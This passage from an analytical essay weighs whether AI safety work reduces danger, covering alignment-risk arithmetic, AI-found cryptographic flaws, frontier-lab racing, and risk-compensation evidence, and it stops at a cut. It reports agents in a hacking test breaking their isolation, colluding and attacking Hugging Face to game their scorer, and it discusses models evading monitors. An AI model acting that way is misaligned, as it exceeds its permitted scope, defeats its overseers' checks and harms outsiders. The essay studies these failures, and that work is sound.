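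A little arithmetic shows when alignment would reduce the total risk. Let *a* be the chance that AGI turns out aligned, *t* the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't, and *m* the chance of catastrophic misuse if it does. The total chance of catastrophe is

(1 − *a*) × *t* + *a* × *m*.

Suppose *t* is 50 percent and *m* is 20 percent. If researchers raise *a* from 30 to 80 percent, the total falls from 41 to 26 percent. But if *m* is 60 percent, the same progress raises the total from 53 to 58 percent. Progress on alignment raises the total only if people in control of AGI are more dangerous than AGI that nobody controls, and there are no good estimates of *m* or *t*.

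Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse easier, but that researchers could in principle find others that don't. Their argument gives no reason to stop looking, because stopping would leave the danger of takeover in place. Anything that reduces *m* helps, whatever the other numbers are. They recommend good governance, methods that keep a misaligned AI from doing damage, and robustness, which includes making models hard to trick.

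The two papers differ on robustness. If a model is hard to trick, criminals can't easily misuse it, but users can't easily get around its owner's rules either, which helps a government or company that wants to misuse the model itself. Someone who mainly fears terrorists will therefore want more robustness than someone who mainly fears dictators.

### The test that broke out

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Companies run such tests to find out how dangerous a model is before relying on it. Nobody meant any harm, and Hugging Face had no part in the test. People at first thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

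The larger number came from an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had worked out a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

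The agents seem to have mainly been trying to get a passing score. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. They soon found one, but reasoned that the automatic scorer would check how they got the answer and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put that check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. Many recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined it anyway. But according to Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

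The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read themselves, so they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which often made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. The investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how much damage the agents under investigation had done.

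California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state accuses the company of endangering the public and alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI had conceded in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

In one sense the test caused the harm, since without it those agents would not have attacked Hugging Face that week. OpenAI had set thousands of agents to work on hacking, given some of them tasks they couldn't complete, and failed to contain them. The incident is closer to the safety test at Chernobyl than to the anthrax letters, because nobody stole anything and the danger came from how the test was run.

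But the test did not create the agents' willingness to cheat. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. Ordinary work also includes tasks that prove impossible, so agents with the same habits could have caused trouble elsewhere, perhaps where it was harder to notice. On this view, the test revealed the problem before companies had given such agents even more important jobs.

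How much credit the test deserves for this depends on what would have happened next. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. The test therefore didn't protect the public from that model, though it may have kept OpenAI from trusting it with other internal work. If California is right that the attack was foreseeable, the test also revealed less than it seems to have, because OpenAI should already have known it could happen.

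The most reasonable conclusion is that training produced the behaviour, the test revealed it, and poor containment allowed it to harm an outsider. OpenAI could have learned nearly as much by running the same test with the agents properly sealed off. The agents would still have found each other and tried to cheat, but they would not have harmed Hugging Face. But the public might have learned much less, because a company can keep quiet about a failure that stays inside its own computers. The break-in brought in outside investigators and contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow its development.

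### Finding a weakness before it matters

Unlike a virologist who makes a flu virus more contagious, a mathematician who finds a flaw in a code has not created a new danger, because the flaw was already there. But a description of the flaw can still help an attacker, so it matters who learns of it and when.

HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is about as favourable a case as defenders could hope for. Signature schemes let a computer check that a website or message is authentic, and HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK. Finding it took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was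 not an expert in that branch of cryptography.

For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a secret key by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but users would have needed keys twice as long to get the promised security, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. Anthropic told the designers in June, before it published the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July after confirming the result.

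Nobody was using HAWK, so criminals couldn't use the attack to break into anything, and defenders avoided adopting a scheme that was weaker than they believed. But people would probably have found the flaw without AI, only later. Two researchers, Van Gent and Pulles, had already made progress toward such an attack, and Van Gent told Universiteit Leiden (2026) that only "one modest step" had been missing.

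The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because governments and companies are already replacing their old cryptography and can still reject a bad replacement. This is less reassuring about the old cryptography, which people will keep using until it has been replaced.

### When the weakness is already in use

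On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had been testing unreleased models, partly to learn what the models could do and partly to give defenders time to act. Both told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They do not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and the new quantum-resistant standards don't share them. The companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, rather than over several years.

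Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency's chief technology officer did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch.

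Whether the discovery helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on timing. Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, about 48 months after the announcement. Suppose the warning cuts that to 24 months. Attackers might eventually find the weakness on their own, or find it sooner because the announcement told them it exists. The table shows how long the systems would be exposed in four invented cases.

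| Attackers find it without the announcement | Attackers find it after the announcement | Months exposed without a warning | Months exposed with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| month 12 | month 6 | 36 | 18 |
| month 36 | month 30 | 12 | 0 |
| month 36 | month 6 | 12 | 18 |
| month 60 | month 18 | 0 | 6 |

The warning reduces exposure if it speeds up defenders more than attackers. It can backfire if it gives attackers a large head start, or if they would otherwise have found the weakness only after everybody had switched.

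Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could soon do the same and makes an early warning more valuable. Their joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She also argues, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. The British agency estimates that quantum-resistant encryption already protects about 70 percent of the country's internet traffic, which is encouraging because it leaves less to fix.

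The greatest danger is probably theft. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the US government asked the AI companies to pause this line of work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused. A thief with the method would not have to search for the weakness, so attackers could know of it almost immediately. Spies may also have been recording encrypted messages for years in the hope of reading them later. Switching to new standards protects only messages sent afterwards.

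Secrecy also has drawbacks. Independent cryptographers can't check a result they haven't seen, and an organisation that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't easily decide what to replace first. For about ten days before the companies explained anything, rumours suggested that all encryption might be about to fail. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) still argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. That seems right for a weakness in systems people already use, provided the government's advice is specific enough to act on. In this case it was, because moving to the new standards fixes the problem whichever algorithms are affected.

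Most security flaws are mistakes in ordinary software rather than in mathematics, and defenders often have no replacement ready for the flawed software. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies also pointed out that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses, but Anthropic acknowledged in its HAWK announcement that models were finding bugs faster than people could check and repair them. Checking can be slow even for experts with time to spare. Claude took about a week to find a better attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it worked. Until defenders can check and repair flaws as quickly as models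 find them, better discovery tools will leave a growing list of known but unfixed weaknesses, which is valuable to anyone who steals it.

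## Does building the most capable AI in order to make it safe reduce the danger?

OpenAI and Anthropic found the new weaknesses in cryptography with unreleased models that are among the most capable yet built. The founders of both companies thought advanced AI could be disastrous and concluded that they should help build it. Both companies justify building highly capable models partly as a way to make AI safe.

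### The case for being at the front

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if "someone other than Google" did it first. *An Open Letter*, a public appeal about OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes the email. That December the two men and several others announced OpenAI, a non-profit company. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interests. In its 2018 charter, the company added that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough.

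Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, made the most detailed version of the argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It gave four reasons why safety researchers need large models. First, the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human level. Second, some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. Third, researchers need to see how methods change as models grow. Fourth, if large models are very dangerous, only experiments on large models will convince people of it. Anthropic admitted that safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, and called the tradeoff a balancing act.

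OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* adds a further step, in which AI first helps people check the work of complex models and later helps to invent better alignment techniques. The whole argument then needs five premises:

1. Somebody will build very powerful AI soon, whatever careful people do.
2. Safety researchers need the most capable models.
3. A careful company at the front makes its rivals safer by more than it makes them faster.
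4. The careful company will slow down when its models become too dangerous.
5. AI will speed up safety research at least as much as it speeds up the rest of AI research.

The claim that powerful AI was coming anyway is the hardest of the five premises to test, because nobody can rerun the past decade without OpenAI. Anthropic's founders also helped make it true. Anthropic says several of them worked out in 2019 how predictably AI improves as models get larger, and then led the training of GPT-3. There is at least some evidence on the other four premises.

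### Access or ownership?

Safety researchers can learn things from strong models that they can't learn from weak ones. Debate, for instance, needed much larger models than Christiano had expected. 700 copies of GPT-3 couldn't have organised an attack on another company, so researchers couldn't have studied that behaviour in GPT-3. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) compares studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

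This comparison by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is hard to reconcile with the company's 2023 statement, which gave the need to study frontier models as a major reason for its existence. If researchers could learn so little from those models, then much of the value of being at the frontier in 2023 was in keeping a place there for later. That probably undervalues the research of the time, but it makes the early safety benefit look smaller than Anthropic suggested.

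Researchers also don't have to own a model to study it. The METR and Redwood Research investigators who reconstructed the Hugging Face attack hadn't built any of the agents. Amodei now wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has begun to do so. A company that didn't care about safety might refuse to let them in. That is a good reason to want a careful company near the front, but not a reason for it to be ahead.

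### Did careful newcomers slow the race?

OpenAI and Anthropic each added a competitor to the race, OpenAI as an alternative to Google and Anthropic as an alternative to OpenAI. ChatGPT then drew Google and Microsoft further into the race. By September 2026, Anthropic was winning it, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Google already had the researchers, the money and an unreleased chatbot, so it would probably have built similar systems eventually. But OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly made the race faster, though nobody knows by how much.

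According to AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, people who defend the strategy fear that criticism of AI companies will mostly discourage the careful ones, so that reckless ones build the most capable AI first.

They also hope that a careful company can influence its rivals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top." When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice. Something similar may have happened with safety policies. Anthropic published rules tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities in September 2023, OpenAI did so three months later, and Google DeepMind did the following May. But governments were asking for such policies at the time, and a policy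 is much easier to copy than a delay.

Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, a critical note on the 2023 statement, complained that the company hadn't discussed how other labs would respond to it, or the enormous incentives it would face to speed up. Amodei now concedes that although a leader does more to improve its rivals' practices, "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that if Anthropic could spread good practices from second place, the only benefit of leading is the extra influence, and the drawback is that everyone else speeds up to catch up. Amodei thinks that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but he doesn't estimate how much influence leading adds or how much it accelerates the field.

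### What the companies promised and what they released

Anthropic held back at first. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This restraint may have kept Anthropic from gaining the position that ChatGPT gave OpenAI.

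Anthropic's restraint became harder to see as it caught up. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, which it presented as better than GPT-4. rahulxyz recalls in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (2026) that this confused readers of LessWrong, because Amodei had said on a podcast that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than anyone else's. GPT-4 was a year old by then, and Amodei's wording was loose enough that releasing a somewhat better model did not clearly break his word.

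In its charter, OpenAI made a more definite promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) leaves it out and instead expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported the omission as the end of the promise, although the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. OpenAI has also dropped "safely" from its mission statement, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

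The argument for building frontier models depends on the builder slowing down at the right moment, and most of the promises to do so have become weaker or vaguer as that moment approached. Neither record proves bad faith, since companies can have good reasons to change their plans.

### Time to use what researchers learn

Supporters of racing sometimes argue that slowing down wouldn't help safety, because safety research advances only when models do. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives two replies.

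The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares the level of capability that a developer can handle safely, which safety research raises, with the level it has reached. In this simple picture, development is safe as long as the level reached stays below the level the developer can handle. Much of safety research consists of tests, such as those for deception or dangerous skills, that warn when the developer is about to cross that limit. The warning is of little use if competition prevents the developer from stopping.

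They also reply that racing leaves less time for safety work between generations of models. Suppose researchers solve ten safety problems a year and a new generation arrives every 12 months. If racing cuts that to six months, they solve only five problems before the next generation arrives. A careful newcomer that persuaded the whole industry to increase its safety work by half would raise the number to seven and a half, still fewer than ten. By this measure, a newcomer reduces the danger only if it increases safety work by a larger factor than it increases the speed of development.

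Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about countries, but their argument has a gap that also matters for companies. In their payoff table, each side gets 1 if both race, and a side that holds back alone gets 0. In the table, racing is therefore the better choice against a rival that is certain to race, though they aren't sure it would be in reality. Their argument depends on being able to change what the rival does, through agreements or threats.

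In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, agrees that safety work takes time, even if AI does most of it. He thinks that people who oppose any significant restraint, yet admit that survival might require it, are in effect planning to die. He wants governments to "build the brakes" now so that they can use them if they choose. He also warns that international controls might concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage, and that better algorithms would make any computing power that escaped the controls more dangerous each year.

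Safety research benefits from access to strong models and from time to study them, but racing provides the models sooner and leaves less time for study. A company that reaches the frontier could still reduce the danger overall if it then uses its lead to wait, but if it starts on the next model instead, it has mostly made the danger arrive sooner.

### AI that does the safety research

Alignment research might take less time if AI could do it. Carlsmith considers this very important, because human alignment researchers are few and slow. OpenAI announced in 2023 that it would build an automated alignment researcher roughly as good as a person, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the company disbanded the team the following year and reportedly never delivered the computing power.

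In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now produced most of the big AI companies' code, though four years earlier it could barely write one sensible line. By September he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI.

Safety research and capabilities research use the same skills, since an agent that can run experiments on a model's honesty can also run experiments on making it smarter. Suppose AI makes every kind of research ten times faster, and a company keeps spending the same share on safety. Its safety researchers get ten times as much done each month, but new models also arrive ten times as often, so each generation gets the same amount of safety work as before. To do more safety work on each generation, the company has to shift effort to safety or wait longer between models.

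AI might also be worse at safety research than at capabilities research. Developers can automatically measure a model's capability by counting the problems it solves, but they have a much harder time measuring whether it would behave well when nobody is watching. An agent trained to get high scores may produce safety research that looks convincing but is unsound.

The share of this automated work that goes to safety matters most, and no audited figure for it is public. In 2023 OpenAI said it was important for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase, but nobody outside can check whether it has. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and let an independent auditor verify it. In their hypothetical example, a company spends 64 percent of its computing power on capabilities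 research and 4 percent on other research. They would cut capabilities research to 19 percent and raise other research to 11 percent, with most of the remainder going to customers. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay runaway AI progress by about a year, and think even that would probably not be enough.

### The companies ask for brakes

In the June essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree, whom the hobbits struggle to rouse in time to save his forest. By autumn he wanted the AI companies to slow down.

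The AI companies' employees had asked first, in July, when 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that automated AI research could carry progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. They wanted the government's help because each company was under pressure not to slow down alone.

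On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, where he trained new models. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) recounts that he had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, and now thought that neither company was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science and still works there, replied that Coxon was right. The Race to the Top depends on recruits like Coxon, and his departure suggests that, at least in his view, Anthropic's practice fell short of its reputation.

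Four days later, Amodei called for slowing the growth of AI's capabilities, and Altman supported the call (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He warned that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He still opposes a halt, but he proposed outside evaluators in every company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreements with China.

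On 30 November, Amodei put numbers to his proposal for pacing AI development. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that he wants a law making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days, which would add up to 12 weeks over six generations of models. It is also delaying the start of training for its own next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) revises the comparison to slowing from 90 to 85.

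The six-week delay is the more impressive step, since a rival could use the time to overtake. But both steps are small compared with the extra year or two that Amodei says could greatly reduce the danger, and he expects to get that time only if everyone slows down together. Fear of China need not rule this out. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. According to *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), a more immediate obstacle is that nobody has worked out what "pacing" would mean in practice.

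### Do they mean it?

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies' interests. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may no longer be a good sales pitch. rahulxyz points out that the companies kept releasing stronger models after endorsing a slowdown, and advises ignoring whatever they say about risk. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that a company preparing to go public should be trusted to police the industry.

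Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that researchers with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad at 10 percent or more. Several people have also given up fortunes to leave the companies and warn about them. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. Robert O'Callahan, a software developer, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) that he signed the July letter because he agrees with it, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere.

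Alexander is convincing about sincerity, but sincere people can still choose a strategy that makes things worse. His evidence also shows that in 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, said he feared an arms race but hoped the organisations that joined later could be made to cooperate. That year Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested a coalition of AI labs under an international body modelled on NATO. Hedley later told the *New Yorker* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

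Gatling misjudged rivals when he expected armies with machine guns to shrink, and the founders of the careful AI companies made a similar mistake. They expected other developers to join them or follow their example, but most tried to beat them instead. Amodei's current plan relies less on goodwill, since he now asks governments to require the cooperation he once hoped companies would offer.

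## How far do these cases predict what AI safety tools will do?

A list of safety inventions that backfired can't tell us how often safety inventions backfire, because people tend to remember the failures. They remember Gatling because he said he wanted to save lives and then built a machine gun, but hardly anyone can name the inventor of the smoke alarm, which does what its makers promised. Seat belts, the Davy lamp and the OxyContin pill entered this debate because somebody claimed they caused deaths, so they are a skewed sample too. A fairer estimate has to start with a whole class of safety measures and count all the results.

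### Counting the successes too

In *When crime prevention harms*, Welsh and Rocque (2014) counted 645 results from 574 crime prevention programmes, including boot camps, drug courts and school anti-bullying schemes. They drew on 15 systematic reviews, all based on searches for both published and unpublished studies. Every study compared people in a programme with people outside it. Offending was significantly lower in the programme group in 36 percent of the results and significantly higher in 3.4 percent. The other 61 percent showed no clear difference. Scared Straight, which takes young offenders into prisons to frighten them out of crime, had the worst record. Two of its seven studies found more offending and none found less.

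Some of the harmful results are probably due to chance. Welsh and Rocque found only 22 significantly harmful results, and chance alone would produce around ten if about 400 of the results came from programmes that had no effect. But small studies can miss real harm, so the 61 percent may include some. The count also leaves out the most famous harmful programme, which gave Massachusetts boys counsellors and summer camps in the 1940s, because none of the 15 reviews covered it. Anyone who knew only that case would greatly overestimate how often such programmes do harm.

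Reviews of risk compensation have mostly found little of it. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, collected 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks in helmets. Eighteen did not support the idea, three were mixed, and two, both from the same British laboratory, supported it. In one of the two, Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, gave volunteers an eye tracker mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. The volunteers in helmets took more risks in laboratory tests, but the helmet could not protect them from anything in those tests, so even if the effect is real, they were not using up any added safety.

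The helmet count is a little too reassuring. Many of the studies found only that helmet wearers behaved more safely, which may only mean that cautious people wear helmets. The reviewers also defined risk compensation narrowly. In a Norwegian experiment, cyclists used to helmets rode more slowly without one, but the reviewers did not count this as support because it did not show anyone riding faster after putting a helmet on. Henderson's decision to slow down when his daughter took off her seat belt would not count under that rule either.

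Some people had a similar worry that vaccinating girls against HPV, the sexually transmitted virus that causes most cervical cancer, would make them feel freer to have sex. *Effects of human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccination programmes* (Henschke, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 225 studies covering more than 132 million people. Girls vaccinated by age 16 had about an 80 percent lower risk of cervical cancer. The six studies that examined sexual activity found no increase, though they measured it only by counting sexually transmitted infections.

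The evidence on face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic is more mixed. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 47 papers and found no consistent evidence for or against risk compensation. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people kept less distance from someone in a mask than from someone without one, but in five of six field experiments they kept at least as much. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) found compensation in Americans' phone location data. After states and counties ordered people to wear masks, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and went to restaurants more. It is unclear whether these changes caused more infections than the masks prevented.

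A reasonable starting guess is that people offset little of the protection from most safety measures by taking more risks, and that few measures backfire. That guess may not hold for AI, since an AI monitor has little in common with a bicycle helmet or a drug court.

In New Things Under the Sun, a newsletter about research on innovation, the economist Matt Clancy gives three reasons why technology as a whole has mostly done good. People usually invent things that they or their customers want. Advanced research takes teams of specialists, and someone who wants to hurt people can't recruit a team openly. Progress also gives better tools to people trying to stop dangerous inventions. Clancy worries that AI could remove the need for a team, so one disturbed person with a good model could develop a biological weapon.

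These are better reasons to expect few malicious inventions than few harmful side effects. Customers wanted CFCs, and chemists developed them in the open.

Clancy also describes the economist Charles Jones's models of how much danger people would accept in exchange for growth. In one example, AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, they run the AI for 40 years. Their incomes grow more than fiftyfold, and they face a one in three chance of extinction. If wellbeing has a ceiling, they stop after four or five years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction, because people who already have most of what they want are less likely to trade safety for more income. But the people in Jones's model weigh the gains and the danger for everyone together,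 which AI companies don't have to do.

### Where AI differs

Unlike brakes, an AI system might try to deceive people by behaving well when it detects a monitor and badly when it doesn't. Antibiotic resistance is a closer comparison. If developers train a model against its monitor, they may remove the misbehaviour the monitor catches and leave the misbehaviour it misses, much as an antibiotic leaves resistant bacteria. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms even though the model was no safer.

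An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute takes the opposite view. It describes AI as a "normal technology", a tool that people can and should keep under control, and calls comparisons with a humanlike intelligence inaccurate. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports both views. Hundreds of agents organised it without being asked, but they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. If AI systems come to work against their overseers, safety tools will fail more often than the older cases suggest. But having no safety tools would also be more dangerous, so this is a reason to trust them less rather than to stop building them.

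The number of people making the decisions also differs. Millions of drivers choose their own speed, and most never work out how much extra risk a seat belt would offset. A few AI companies employ people to measure how well each safeguard works and plan around the results, so they are more likely than drivers to take extra risks that cancel a safety gain, and a single decision can be enough to cancel it. But governments can watch a few companies more easily than millions of drivers, and it helped in the same way that only a few companies made CFCs. Researchers will find the effects harder to study because they will have only a few AI companies to compare, while Cohen and Einav could compare 50 states.

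The Knight essay predicts that most organisations will adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. It draws on about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, most of which still relied on decades-old statistical methods. If hospitals and courts are this cautious, a better monitor won't quickly persuade them to hand over their work to AI. AI companies are much less cautious and already have AI write most of their code, so a monitor could change what they do much sooner.

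Some AI failures may also be impossible to correct. If one safety measure in 26 makes things slightly worse, the other 25 can easily make up for it, but they may not make up for one that leads to a catastrophe, so a low base rate of harmful measures is not very reassuring. Airlines became safer by learning from crashes, which works only if enough people survive to learn. Still, the same reasoning applies to leaving out a safety measure that would have prevented the catastrophe. The possibility of catastrophe makes both mistakes more serious, but it is not evidence of which is more likely. Most AI failures so far have been small enough to recover from.

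AI has a clear advantage over aircraft because developers can test a model thousands of times and replace it quickly. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of ChatGPT within days, whereas regulators grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months. This advantage should help developers catch a backfire early if their tests resemble real use. The Knight essay describes a case where the tests did not, involving a tool that Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the clues it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the sepsis.

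*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that problems like this are familiar from other industries and that older safety engineering still applies to AI. Like Perrow, it attributes much of the danger to how the parts of a system, including the people, interact. Quick updates can make those interactions harder to study, because a company that changes its models every few weeks is always running a combination of model, monitor and staff that nobody has watched for long.

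### Signs that people will use up a safety gain

Road safety researchers have tried to predict which measures drivers will offset. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reviews two lists of relevant factors. Rune Elvik expected drivers to compensate more when a measure is easy to notice, has a large effect, or prevents accidents rather than making them less severe, and when they gain something by driving differently. Elvik also expected more compensation when drivers had already been adjusting to the danger. For example, people who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when someone widens it. This matches Trammell's condition that safety work can backfire only if danger was holding people back. Hedlund's list adds that people can't compensate if rules tightly control what they do.

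Drivers share the danger they create, and they aren't competing to build the fastest car. For AI, it makes sense to keep the two most useful items from these lists, whether people notice the protection and whether they gain by using up the added safety, and to add four features that mattered in other cases. The table scores two AI tools on each, from 0 (no) to 2 (clearly yes). One is a monitor that a company uses to watch its own AI agents, and the other is training that makes a chatbot less likely to flatter its users. The scores are judgements, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

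| Feature | Question to ask | Agent monitor | Less flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed protection | Do the people who choose how much risk to take know they are better protected? | 2 | 0 |
| Gain from using it up | Would they earn, save or enjoy much more by taking more risk? | 2 | 1 |
| Harm to others | Would most of the extra harm fall on people who had no say? | 2 | 0 |
| Delayed harm | Could the harm stay hidden until the decision is hard to reverse? | 1 | 1 |
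| Rivals copy | Would competitors use the same tool to move faster? | 2 | 0 |
| Other uses | Could someone use the tool to cause harm, or for a riskier purpose? | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 3 |

The monitor scores high because the company knows its catch rate and saves money by giving agents more work, and because those agents can harm outsiders, as OpenAI's did. Some failures would be obvious at once, but an agent could also leave a flaw in software that nobody finds for months. A less flattering chatbot mostly protects the person using it, who may not notice any change. It gets a point for gain because people might rely more on a chatbot that seems frank. It gets another for other uses because the same kind of training could make a chatbot push its owner's opinions.

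On the same scale, seat belts might score 2 and CFCs 11, which fits what happened, though scoring is easy when you already know the outcome. Antibiotics would also score high, and they have done far more good than harm. So the score indicates how much of a safety gain people are likely to lose, not whether any of it will be left. MCAS would score low, since the pilots didn't know about it and could hardly have taken more risks because of it. It backfired because it was badly designed. The new OxyContin pill probably did harm because dependent people switched to something worse. Anyone judging an AI tool should therefore also ask whether it works and what people would use instead of what it blocks.

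### When a weak rule lowers safety

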